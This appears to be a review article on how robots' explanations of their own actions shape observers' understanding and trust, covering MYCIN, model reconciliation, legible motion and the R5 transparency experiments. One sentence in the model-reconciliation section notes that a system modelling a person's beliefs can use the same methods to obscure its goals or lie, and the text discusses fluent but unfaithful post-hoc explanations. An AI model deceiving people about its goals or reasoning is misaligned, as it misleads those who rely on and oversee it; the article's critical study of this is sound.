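# What robots' explanations of their own actions tell observers about their abilities and mental states

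## What it means to understand a robot and to trust it appropriately

A self-explanation is an account that an artificial agent gives of its own action, in speech, in text or on a display. In the 1970s, programmers gave this ability to a simulated robot arm and to a program that advised doctors, and engineers have since given it to robots that move among people. They mostly aimed to win people's acceptance or trust. Whether a robot's account gives people truer beliefs about it is a separate question, and answering it requires some agreement on what it means to understand a robot and how much trust is appropriate.

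When a delivery robot stops halfway down a hospital corridor, a nurse coming the other way with a trolley might want to know whether it has detected her, the trolley or a wet patch on the floor, or has detected nothing because a sensor has failed. She might want to know what it is trying to do, since a robot that is giving way will start again once she has passed and one that is waiting for a lift will not. She might also wonder whether it can steer round a trolley in such a narrow space. The stop looks the same in every case, so behaviour alone tends to leave an observer unsure.

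*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) describes a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The operator will see nothing odd in this if he or she knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but will suspect a fault if he or she understands that it is supposed to be flying back to base.

The nurse's mental model of the robot is the set of beliefs she uses to understand it and predict what it will do. She may be confident in beliefs that are false. Tested understanding is how well her beliefs match the facts when someone scores them. A researcher might ask her ten questions that can be checked against the robot's log, such as whether it had detected her before it stopped, and find that she gets six right. The researcher might also ask her to predict whether the robot would stop for an empty wheelchair. Simulatability is how accurately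 an observer can predict a system's response to new inputs like that one. Perceived understanding is how well the nurse says she understands the robot, usually on a rating scale. It is easier to collect than a test score, but field studies have found that the two can diverge.

The definition of self-explanation does not specify how the explanation is generated. A program may take it from a record of its decisions, fill in a template, or use a language model to compose something plausible after the fact. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the action, and a fluent explanation can be largely unfaithful.

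Much of the robotics literature discusses these topics under the heading of transparency, but it uses the word inconsistently. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, reviewed work on robots that share control with people. Some of that work defines transparency as the user's understanding of what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Other work treats it as a property of the interface, and some equates it with the robot giving explanations. Under that last definition, a robot that explains itself would count as transparent even if nobody understood it better as a result, and the claim that explanations help would be true by definition.

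### What a machine's mental states are

An explanation such as "I saw someone coming" attributes a mental state to the robot. For a machine, "mental state" means an internal state that works like a belief, perception, goal or intention, and the term does not imply that the robot is conscious.

Suppose the corridor robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that a person is ahead. Its detector fires 90 per cent of the time when someone is there and 10 per cent of the time when no one is. If the detector fires, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. This probability functions as a belief because it changes with the evidence and guides what the robot does.

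The robot's goal is represented separately, by the rewards or costs that a designer assigns to outcomes. If hitting a person has a cost of 100, waiting has a cost of 1, and p is the probability that someone is ahead, then driving on has an expected cost of 100p, so the robot waits whenever p is above 0.01. It would stop at a probability of 0.05 as well as at 0.9, so a bystander who concludes from the stop that the robot is sure it has seen someone has overlooked the costs. Partially observable Markov decision processes extend this scheme to plan several steps ahead, and the robots in several experiments on trust use them.

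Other robots work from a ranked list of drives, without using probabilities. Avoiding a collision might rank above delivering the parcel, and delivering the parcel above recharging. The highest-ranked active drive controls the wheels and is the robot's current goal.

People disagree about whether robots literally have beliefs and intentions or whether these words are only convenient shorthand. Researchers can score an observer's understanding of a robot without settling this question. In the functional sense, "the robot believes someone is ahead" is correct if the robot's internal estimate for this was high at the time and incorrect if it was low. An engineer can look up the estimate.

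### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the robot says or does. Some studies call it compliance and measure it as the share of recommendations a person follows. In Lee and See's scheme, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The last step often fails. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves, so low reliance doesn't necessarily mean low trust.

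Trust is calibrated when it is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) falls short of it. For the corresponding behaviour, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation misuse and neglect of it disuse. They add that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' benefits.

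An invented example shows the consequences of each error. A robot reports whether the corridor round the next corner is clear. It is right in 48 of 50 reports by day and 30 of 50 at night. A porter who ignores the robot and judges for himself is right 40 times out of 50, day or night.

| What the porter does | Right by day (of 50) | Right at night (of 50) | Right in total (of 100) | Reports followed |
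|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 48 | 30 | 78 | 100% |
| Never follows the robot | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0% |
| Follows it by day only | 48 | 40 | 88 | 50% |

The porter who always follows the robot makes ten extra mistakes at night through misuse, and the porter who never follows it makes eight extra mistakes by day through disuse. If an explanation persuaded a porter who never followed the robot to always follow it, his trust would rise and his reliance would go from nothing to 100 per cent, but he would be right slightly less often than before.

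This is why Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, argue that explanations should align trust with what the robot can do, and reject the common aim of raising trust. They recommend measuring success with both a trust questionnaire and a behavioural measure such as compliance. Even together, these measures can mislead a researcher who doesn't know when the robot was right. In the table, for example, the best policy follows only half of the reports.

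The robot's overall accuracy would not have helped the porter much either. If he knew only that the robot is right 78 per cent of the time and that he is right 80 per cent of the time without it, he would sensibly ignore it and miss the improvement it offers by day. Lee and See use the term specificity for how closely trust tracks a particular function of the system, or a particular moment and situation. Sanneman and Shah illustrate the need for it with a semi-autonomous vehicle that was trained mostly on motorway driving and performs worse on city streets. They still see a use for overall figures, such as the distance a vehicle covers between failures, because drivers can't try out every situation in advance and need a starting point for unfamiliar ones.

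### Programs and robots that answer for their actions

Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, described an early self-explaining robot that existed only on a screen. The program moved toy blocks with a simulated arm and conversed with a person by teletype. While carrying out a command, it stored parts of its tree of subgoals. Asked why it had cleared off a cube, it replied that it did so to put the cube on a large green one. Asked why it did that, it said it was building a stack, and asked why once more, it said the user had asked it to. When Winograd asked why it had dropped a block that it never dropped, the program found no such event in memory and declined to explain it. He wrote that the stored tree gave the system "some understanding of its own motives", a very literal use of mental vocabulary. But the program could not inspect the details of its own code,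 so it could not say whether one pyramid can support another until it had an example.

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, applied a similar idea to expert advice. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules collected from specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues show how its explanations worked in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. When MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, the doctor can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then prints its current goal of determining the organism's category, three relevant facts already established about the organism, and the rule it is trying to apply. The rule is that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, for a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up one level, to the goal of identifying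 the organism. Typing HOW moves down instead, to the rule or the doctor's earlier answer that established a fact.

MYCIN's explanations came from a history tree, a record of every goal and rule it had tried, with the reasons for any failure. The tree is a clear case of privileged access, information a system has about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. It also made the explanations largely faithful, except for information about the control program, the part of MYCIN that determines which rule to try when. Programmers had written that information into the explanation routines by hand, and the routines did not read the control program itself.

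Faithful accounts still did not tell doctors why a rule was correct. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, points out that MYCIN could display a rule and the goal it served but had no representation of the rule's justification. The same review reports that early expert systems failed to catch on because their expert users did not understand the reasoning behind the advice. Scott and colleagues, however, had expected experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions.

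As robots entered homes, the worry about false beliefs became an ethical one. In September 2010, a group from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences drafted five principles for people who design, sell and use robots, at a retreat of two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The principles went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) published them formally in *Principles of robotics*. Under the fourth, robots should not be designed deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and their "machine nature should be transparent". The drafters had in mind a manufacturer who claims that a robot toy has needs which cost money to meet, once its user has grown attached to it. Their version for the general public includes the phrase "the illusion of emotions and intent", so they differ greatly from Winograd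 on reading mental words literally. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questioned whether the fourth principle is correct as a statement about the nature of robots.

Boden and colleagues call the fourth principle the hardest to phrase, and they were unsure how to put it into practice. They suggested visible bar codes and a public register of what each robot does. They did not suggest having robots explain their own actions, and a toy that did so in terms of what it wants might strengthen the illusion that the principle is meant to prevent.

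A year after the principles went online, a team at Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories presented a robot that people could question about its behaviour. In an example from *Explaining robot actions* (Lomas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2012), a person asks "Why did you turn left there?" and the robot answers "I detected a person at the end of the hallway." The robot planned its movements in a mathematical form that few users could read, so the team had to translate it into language they could understand. The stated aim was to increase trust. The answer is useful because it tells the listener what the robot detected, but it doesn't explain whether the robot turned to avoid the person or for some other reason, or how often it detects people who are not there.

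### Purpose, process and performance

Lee and See sort what a person might learn about an automated system into purpose, process and performance. Purpose is why designers built the system and whether it is working within the uses they intended. Process is how it operates, that is, whether its algorithms suit the situation. Performance is what it does and has done, including how reliably. Sanneman and Shah give an example of each for a factory robot. The robot would explain its purpose by telling a co-worker that it can lift and move parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense whether someone is in its workspace. It would explain its process by saying that it follows pre-programmed schedules and cannot move any object outside them. It would explain its performance by saying that it places items correctly 90 per cent of the time.

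Each sentence helps prevent a different mistake. A worker who knows only the 90 per cent figure may still walk into the robot's path, assuming it will stop, while one who knows only that it cannot sense people does not know how often to check its placements. Lee and See add that people infer one basis for trust from another, for example when they conclude from a run of good performance that the process must be sound. They hold that trust based on only one of these is more fragile than trust based on several.

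A robot's purpose in this sense differs from its current goal. The delivery robot's purpose is to carry supplies round a hospital, but when it stops, its goal may be to let a trolley pass. Lyons's "intentional model" covers why the robot exists and how it will generally treat people, while his "task model" covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities in the present conditions and its errors. He adds an "analytical model" of how the robot makes decisions and an "environment model" of what it detects around it. The nurse's questions in the corridor fall mostly under the task and environment models. The sentences for the factory robot would be more useful in training, before she encountered the machine.

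These lists come from theory and older research on automation, and Lyons remarked in 2013 that few studies had examined how transparency affects people and robots working together. Sanneman and Shah also point out that when a robot explains itself, its performance includes how well it explains as well as how well it does the task. A robot may recognise objects very well and report its accuracy correctly, yet explain poorly which factors led it to a particular answer or where it is likely to go wrong. A listener who has seen it do the task well has no particular reason to expect poor explanations.

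## The argument that a robot's own account adds information

The argument is that a robot's own account could give an observer new information because any one action fits many combinations of belief, goal and ability. A stop in the corridor, for example, looks the same whatever caused it. People guess at the cause from what they know about other people, but robots sense the world and break down in ways people do not, so some of these guesses will be wrong. If the robot's report depends on its internal state, an observer can use it to rule out explanations that the action left open.

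### What an action leaves open

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes an autonomous car preparing to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in. The car brakes hard and stops. It could have slowed smoothly, or kept its speed, expecting the other vehicle to yield. A car that puts safety far above speed might stop hard here, but so might a less cautious car that detected the other vehicle late, or one that cannot brake gently.

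Watching a robot for longer doesn't always help. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous car on a motorway with no other cars nearby. The car will keep to its lane and drive at the speed limit however it trades efficiency against distance from other cars. This behaviour leaves the trade-off "under-determined", so a passenger could ride in the car for an hour and learn nothing about it.

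Goals and abilities are particularly hard to separate. Montese works with a method that counts what an agent does in each situation and builds a graph of probabilities from the counts. It measures the agent's intention to achieve something as the probability that the agent will achieve it from its present situation. Suppose a delivery robot at a junction goes on to reach the lift in 90 runs out of 100. Its designers may have attached a high reward to the lift, or the other corridor may usually be shut. The measured intention is 0.9 either way. Montese is developing a correction that compares this figure with the highest probability possible if the robot chose every action to reach the lift. If that is also 0.9, the robot is already doing all it can to get there.

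Failures can be even less informative than successes. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) point out in *Expressing Robot Incapability* that a robot may fail before anyone can see what it was attempting. An arm that grips a cup too heavy to lift and stays still looks much like one holding the cup in place.

### Filling the gap with human analogies

Serena Booth, a robotics researcher at MIT, says that people will build conceptual models of robots whether or not anyone helps them. *How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022) reports that she and her colleagues applied a theory from cognitive science, which holds that people approach something new by looking for something familiar that resembles it. A robot arm shaped like a human arm leads people to expect human movement, and they become confused when it moves differently.

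People may also credit a robot with elaborate thoughts. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, report an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a man trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot. He moved a ball from under one cup to another while the robot was looking away. When explaining what the robot did next, 19 per cent of the viewers said it believed the man was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have beliefs about people's beliefs. The viewers who attributed such a belief to Pepper were less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a negotiation over resources.

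*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) reports four experiments, with 155 participants, on what people assume about a robot's senses. In the videos, Pepper faced two containers. An experimenter put a ball in one of them, drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was, and it answered by pointing. An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at one of the robot's arms before the robot pointed. A glance at the arm on the ball's new side implied that the participant thought the robot knew the ball had been moved.

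When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who glanced in time expected the robot to point to the old position, as a person would. When it was transparent, 4 out of 10 expected the old position and 6 the new one, which is close to chance. The participants apparently assumed that the robot could not see through something a person couldn't, but were unsure whether it could see as well as a person. Because the robot in the videos had no working vision, the glances can't be used to measure how often such assumptions are wrong. A real robot with a sensor that penetrates curtains would have surprised most of the participants.

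In a further version, the containers made distinctive sounds, so a person behind the opaque curtain could have followed the ball by ear. Only eight people glanced in time, all at the same arm. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that these people assumed the robot could hear the move and work out what it meant. However, they also report that the glances went to the side where the ball had been, which under their own scheme would mean the opposite. One of the two statements must be an error, and eight glances would be weak evidence anyway.

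Thellman and Ziemke (2021) argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that a robot's explanations depend on people being able to judge what the robot knows from its perception. The title is their name for the difficulty of making that judgement. If a robot says "I stopped because of the trolley", a listener who doesn't realise that it can detect trolleys through a closed door may look for the wrong trolley.

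### What a report can add

Suppose that a delivery robot has halted in the corridor, and that 70 per cent of such halts are due to an obstacle and 30 per cent to a faulty sensor. The robot is equally likely to halt in either case, so the sight of it standing still leaves the probability of a fault at 30 per cent. Now suppose it can also issue a fault report, and does so in 95 per cent of faults and 5 per cent of obstacle cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after a report is

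(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.32 ≈ 0.89.

The report is 19 times as likely when there is a fault as when there is an obstacle (0.95 / 0.05). This likelihood ratio determines how much a listener should revise their estimate of the probability of a fault. The halt has a ratio of 1, so it did not change that estimate. The absence of a report is also evidence, since the probability of a fault falls to about 2 per cent if the robot halts without issuing one.

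A different program might produce the same sentence in half of all halts, whatever the cause. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 halts.

| Cause of the halt | Number of halts | Fault reports that track the cause | Fault reports issued at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | 300 | 285 | 150 |
| Obstacle | 700 | 35 | 350 |
| Share of reports that are true | – | 89% | 30% |

The random reports give no information to a listener who knows that they are random, so her estimate stays at 30 per cent. A listener who assumes that they are as reliable as the first program's reports will still raise her estimate to 89 per cent when she hears one, and 350 of the 500 she hears will be false. When the robot is silent, she will lower her estimate to 2 per cent, although the true figure is still 30. Her beliefs would have been more accurate if the robot had never explained itself, yet she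 would probably say that she understood it better than before. She could not tell from the wording of the reports which program the robot was using, so she would have to check some of them against the actual causes.

### When a report helps

The rise from 30 to 89 per cent was an improvement because the robot had access to the relevant state and reported it faithfully, and because the report addressed what the listener was unsure about and the listener understood it. A self-explanation can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

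Robots have privileged access to their own states less often than one might suppose. In the example, some part of the robot must have been able to detect that the sensor had failed. *Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights* (2022) describes a robot that misrecognises an object and cannot report this cause directly because it is not aware of the failure. A robot has the same difficulty when a sensor covered in dirt returns a high-confidence "all clear". Experiments are needed to establish how far present systems have such access.

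A robot with access to its own state may still be wrong about the world. If the corridor robot mistakes a coat stand for a person, "I detected a person" correctly describes what made it stop. A nurse who can see that no one is there may learn more from this explanation than from one that is also right about the corridor, because it shows her that the detector makes this kind of mistake. If she can't see round the corner, she will better understand why the robot stopped but wrongly believe that someone is in the corridor.

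An explanation can be faithful without being complete. *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* (2022) describes explanations as inherently incomplete approximations of the decision processes behind them. But completeness is a poor guide to whether an explanation will inform an observer. In the corridor example, "My front sensor has failed" leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the robot, yet it has a likelihood ratio of 19 if the robot issues it at the rates given above. A detailed paragraph about detection thresholds and route costs would have a ratio of 1 if a language model wrote the same paragraph after every halt.

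Which explanation is relevant depends on what the listener has misunderstood. Thellman and de Graaf point out that people do not want to hear every belief, goal, sub-goal and rejected action that a system has tracked. When people ask why a robot did something, they often mean why it did not do something else, without naming the alternative. A nurse who asks "Why did you stop?" may be thinking "instead of going round me". If the robot truthfully answered that it stopped because the floor was wet, a cleaner would be satisfied, but the nurse still would not know whether it had detected her.

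The listener also has to understand the report, which takes more than plain vocabulary. Before each video in Thellman and Ziemke's last experiment, 32 participants read an on-screen statement of what the robot could perceive, for example that it could see through structures opaque to humans. Another 33 read nothing. In the informed group, 24 of 38 glances were correct (63 per cent), compared with 16 of 36 in the other group (44 per cent). The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), but on the opaque-curtain trial alone the statement raised accuracy by 42 percentage points (p = 0.020).

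Thellman and Ziemke suggest that assumptions drawn from human perception may have been too strong for the text to change. They conclude that verbal information given before a first encounter might be of limited value. The experiment was too small to settle this, because with only 74 glances, a true benefit of 19 points would usually miss significance. The text also came from the experimenters and described a standing ability, so the experiment did not test a robot's account of its own action. It does show that people can read a clear and true sentence about a robot's senses and still predict wrongly, since more than a third of the glances by people who had read the text went to the wrong arm.

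### Explanation as a correction to the listener's model

If a useful report has to address the listener's mistake, a robot needs a way to identify it. One method from planning research, called model reconciliation, treats this as a search problem. The robot has a model of its own abilities, surroundings and goals, and a second model that estimates what the person believes about them. It chooses the plan that is best according to its own model. If that plan is not the best according to the person's model, the robot searches for corrections to the person's model that would make it the best.

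Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, illustrate this argument with the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Before it moves, it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the toppling thinks tucking the arm is pointless, because in his model the robot could carry the block without doing so. His model lacks three facts that are in the robot's model: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

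The robot could tell him all three, but it only needs to tell him that moving requires a tucked arm, because once he knows this, the four-step plan is the shortest one that works. Sreedharan and colleagues call the shortest correction of this kind a minimally complete explanation. If C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in that model, the explanation is the smallest set of changes that turns the person's model into one where C(π, M) = C*(M). A search program finds it by starting from the person's model and trying changes that bring it closer to the robot's model until the condition holds.

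A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose he later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso. Since he still does not know that tucking the arm lowers it, he will think the robot has left out a step. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore define a slightly longer explanation that still works after any further correction to what the person believes. Here the robot would explain both that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. A porter who works with the robot every day would benefit more from the longer version, while a visitor may only need the short one.

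In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues apply the idea to search and rescue and test it with people in a mock version of the task. A commander outside a damaged building has a map from before the disaster. The robot inside finds that rubble has closed some passages and that other routes have opened. When its route puzzles the commander, the robot reports only the map changes that make that route the best one, to avoid overloading someone who is running the whole operation. Alternatively, the robot could avoid the need to explain by taking the route the commander expects, which the researchers call an explicable plan. That route may be less efficient, and it will be impossible if rubble blocks it.

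The theory makes strong assumptions about the listener. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their basic version treats the person as perfectly rational and able to notice any better plan. The theory also assumes the robot knows what the person believes. That is reasonable for a rescue team that starts with a shared blueprint, but a hospital robot knows little about the beliefs of a visitor it has just met.

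Model reconciliation is mainly a theory of relevance, and it largely assumes that the other conditions hold. The basic procedure brings the person's model closer to the robot's without checking the robot's model against the world. If the robot has wrongly marked an open passage as blocked, it will tell a commander whose map was right that the passage is blocked. Sreedharan and colleagues also show that a system that models a person's beliefs can use the same methods to obscure its goals or to lie.

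### Reasons in terms of beliefs and goals

Model reconciliation determines which facts to convey, but not how to word them. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who study how people explain behaviour, argue that robots should use the terms people use for one another. According to Miller's summary in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they reason that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, and so will expect explanations that use the same concepts as explanations of human behaviour. Psychologists call these concepts folk psychology. People use them to explain an intentional action by the beliefs and desires that were the agent's reasons for it, and an accident by its causes.

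On this view, "I stopped because I thought someone was coming and I wanted to let them pass" is a suitable explanation for a deliberate halt, and "I stopped because my wheel motor overheated" for an involuntary one. Thellman and de Graaf point out that a robot would need to tell its intentional actions from accidental events before it could choose the right form of explanation. They also warn that the right form is not enough, because saying that the robot had some goal that stopping might serve explains very little unless the listener knows which goal it was.

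There is some evidence that people like explanations of this kind. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,300 explanations of a vehicle's behavior in 14 scenarios and asked people to rate explanations for quality and trustworthiness. The raters preferred explanations in terms of purpose to those that described what would have happened in other circumstances. How purposeful an explanation seemed was the best predictor of both ratings, whether a person or a machine was driving. However, a person can rate an explanation highly without being able to predict the vehicle's behavior any better.

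Familiar language may cause some of the errors that explanations are supposed to correct. "I saw you" is short and natural, but it can lead the listener to assume that the robot has human eyesight, with the same range and the same inability to see through curtains. If the robot detects people by their body heat, the sentence is correct in the functional sense, but the listener would still misjudge what the robot could detect next. Adding a few words about the sensor might help, though Thellman and Ziemke's participants did not always apply such information when they had it.

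A robot's explanation can also be in the first person even if its content came from outside the robot. In Montese's sample answer, the car that braked explains that it had intended both to change lanes and to stay safe, and that it put safety first when it detected the other vehicle. She is extending her method, which works from observations of what an agent does, to produce such explanations. An outsider with the same driving data could write the same answer in the third person. The answer might be good, and more useful than anything a passenger could work out alone, but it would not rest on privileged access.

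### Teaching observers without words

If careful analysis of behaviour can reveal so much, perhaps robots should behave in more revealing ways instead of explaining themselves in words. Belkaid's *Explanation through behavior* proposes a framework along these lines, in which people would understand robots through the same brain mechanisms they use to understand each other.

Robots can make their goals clearer by how they move. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguishes legible motion, which helps an observer work out the robot's goal, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects when the goal is already known. The two can conflict. A delivery robot that will turn left at the end of a corridor might take the shortest path and swing left at the last moment, as someone who knew its destination would expect. If it drifts left early,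 it travels further but shows a stranger where it is going. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes how a robot can plan such detours by modeling the observer as updating beliefs about its goal by Bayes' rule. The timing of a movement can also convey how confident the robot is.

Kwon and colleagues apply a similar idea to failure. When their simulated robot cannot lift a cup, its gripper stays on the cup while its elbow rises, because the program makes the rest of the body imitate the movement the gripper would have made. The robot then returns to its starting position and tries again. In a user study, people identified the goal and the cause of the failure better from these movements than from a robot that simply repeated the failed action. The technique covers only a narrow range of tasks, in which something stops the gripper from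 moving further. It also starts only once the robot has detected that it cannot complete the task, so, like a spoken report, it requires the robot to have access to information about its own state.

Designers can teach people how a robot generally behaves by choosing which examples to show them. Huang (2019) notes in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* that a passenger who only rides in an autonomous car may need hours or days to learn how it drives, and will have a poor mental model of it until then. Huang and colleagues wrote a program that selects informative examples to show people beforehand. Cautious and aggressive cars behave alike on an empty road, so that example has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the program skips it. An example in which the car has to merge next to another vehicle helps distinguish them, because a cautious car is more likely to brake and an aggressive one is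 more likely to cut in front.

The program that chooses the examples needs a model of how people learn from them. A perfect reasoner would discard every objective that would not have produced exactly the path shown, but people cannot judge paths so precisely. Huang and colleagues therefore tried several less strict models. In some of these, a candidate objective becomes less probable the further its ideal path lies from the path shown, in proportion to e^(−λd), where d is the distance and λ sets how sharply the probability falls. They showed people examples chosen using each model and tested simulatability by asking them to predict the car's behaviour in new situations. Examples chosen using one of the less strict models led to significantly better predictions than those chosen for a perfect reasoner, while the other models produced about the same results as the perfect-reasoner model. People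 predicted best when the examples also covered every strategy the car might use, such as braking to merge behind another vehicle and cutting in front of it.

According to Zewe, Booth and her colleagues came to a compatible recommendation by reviewing 35 papers on human–robot teaching in light of theories of how people learn concepts. One of these theories implies that people need to see a task in different environments and see the robot make mistakes, but researchers often show them the same task many times. Booth was still planning to test the recommendation when Zewe wrote.

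Thellman and Ziemke's third experiment gives some direct evidence that people can learn from watching a robot. Participants saw five trials in which the robot behaved either as if it could see through the opaque curtain or as if it could not see through the transparent one. On the first trial, 26 per cent of their glances were correct. The figure rose to 64 per cent on the second, after a single observation, and was 73, 75 and 69 per cent on the last three. The ball changed sides each time, so nobody could succeed by always looking at the same arm. Each percentage is based on 20 to 26 glances, and participants may have learned only a rule about where the robot would point, without forming any belief about its vision. Still, the trend was clearer than the overall effect of the written information.

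Demonstrations work best for things that stay the same, such as what a robot can detect or how it weighs safety against speed. They are less useful to a nurse who wants to know why a robot has just stopped. She may have seen it stop for both obstacles and faulty sensors during training, but if the two kinds of stop look alike, she will still put the probability of a fault at 30 per cent.

Designers could make halts for obstacles look different from halts for faults. Kwon and colleagues mention earlier work in which a robot moved back and forth when an obstacle blocked it. If the corridor robot did this at 95 per cent of obstacles and in 5 per cent of faults, then seeing it stand still would raise the probability of a fault to 89 per cent, even if the robot said nothing. The robot would have to tell the two cases apart, and the nurse would have to know what the movement meant.

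## Experiments that score what observers believe about a robot

A small tracked robot called R5 may stand still to scan for obstacles, to wait for help because its motors are straining, or to save its battery by shutting down for a while. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) let people watch R5, showed some of them a live display of what its control program was doing, and then scored everyone's beliefs about the robot.

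### R5 and its six drives

R5 searches a space for people, as a robot might after a building collapses. It runs on an Arduino, an inexpensive hobbyist circuit board, and measures distances with infrared and ultrasonic sensors. A passive infrared sensor on its head responds to body heat. Its control program, Instinct, is a reactive planner. A reactive planner starts with a plan that people have written in advance and checks the sensors, usually several times a second, to decide which part to carry out. Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019) explain in *Instinct* that many earlier robots built a model of the world and worked out a plan before acting, which was too slow when their surroundings changed quickly.

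The top level of R5's plan is a ranked list of six drives. Each drive has a releaser, which is the set of conditions under which it may run. On every cycle, the planner gives control to the highest-priority drive whose conditions hold.

| Drive, highest priority first | When it can run | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | R5 is close to an obstacle and is not busy confirming that a person is there | Shuts down for a fixed interval |
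| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example on a steep slope | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | R5 has travelled some way since it last confirmed a person, is near an obstacle and senses heat | Moves about and shows coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side |
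| Roam | R5 is not asleep | Drives around, slowing and turning for obstacles |

Sleep is at the top of the list, but its priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept. The robot can sleep only near an obstacle, because someone might trip over it if it slept in the middle of the floor.

Suppose R5 is roaming and comes to someone sitting in a chair. Its heat sensor responds, so Detect Human takes over and the lights start to flash. The flashing is meant to make the person move, because movement keeps setting off the heat sensor and R5 treats this as confirmation that someone is there. If its tracks then jam, Protect Motors takes over and the robot stops. An onlooker would see R5 wander up, flash its lights and stop, and could explain this in many ways.

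While it runs, Instinct reports the status of every element of the plan, including whether the element has succeeded, failed or is still in progress. A program called ABOD3 uses these reports to draw the plan as a diagram and highlight the active elements. The display therefore has privileged access to the planner's own record, which makes it about as faithful as MYCIN's history tree. It was far from complete, however, because the researchers hid the lower levels of the plan to keep it readable and showed mainly the drives. A viewer could see that Detect Human was active but not the conditions that had released it.

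### Scores with and without the display

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of about five minutes in which R5 moved around a pen full of objects and a researcher interacted with it. Twenty-two saw only the robot, and 23 also saw the display. Wortham and colleagues had matched the two groups as closely as they could, giving priority to gender and the number of programmers. Afterwards, participants described in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A single researcher gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for accuracy, without knowing who had written it or which video they had watched. The question about stopping turned out to be ambiguous, so Wortham and colleagues dropped it, leaving a total score from 0 to 6.

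The second experiment took place over three days at a science museum in Bristol. There, 55 adults watched the real robot for at least three minutes and filled in a paper questionnaire. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the display during some periods and was off during others.

| | Online, robot only | Online, with display | Museum, robot only | Museum, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
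| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

People who saw the display were clearly more accurate, both online (p = 0.0065) and in the museum (p = 0.0013), but the size of the benefit is less certain. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 0.5 to 2.6 points online and much the same in the museum. Scores also varied more among people who had the display (the standard deviation was about 2.1 points, against 1.4 without it), so it may have helped some a great deal and others hardly at all.

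The museum scores are harder to interpret than the online ones because the maximum score is unclear. Wortham and colleagues reworded the question about stopping so that it clearly referred to the times when all the robot's lights went out, and they included it in the analysis. With four questions worth two points each, the maximum should be 8, but the published table still gives the range as 0 to 6. Visitors with the display earned 44 per cent of the marks if the maximum was 8, or 59 per cent if it was 6. The comparison between the two museum groups holds either way, because both answered the same questions.

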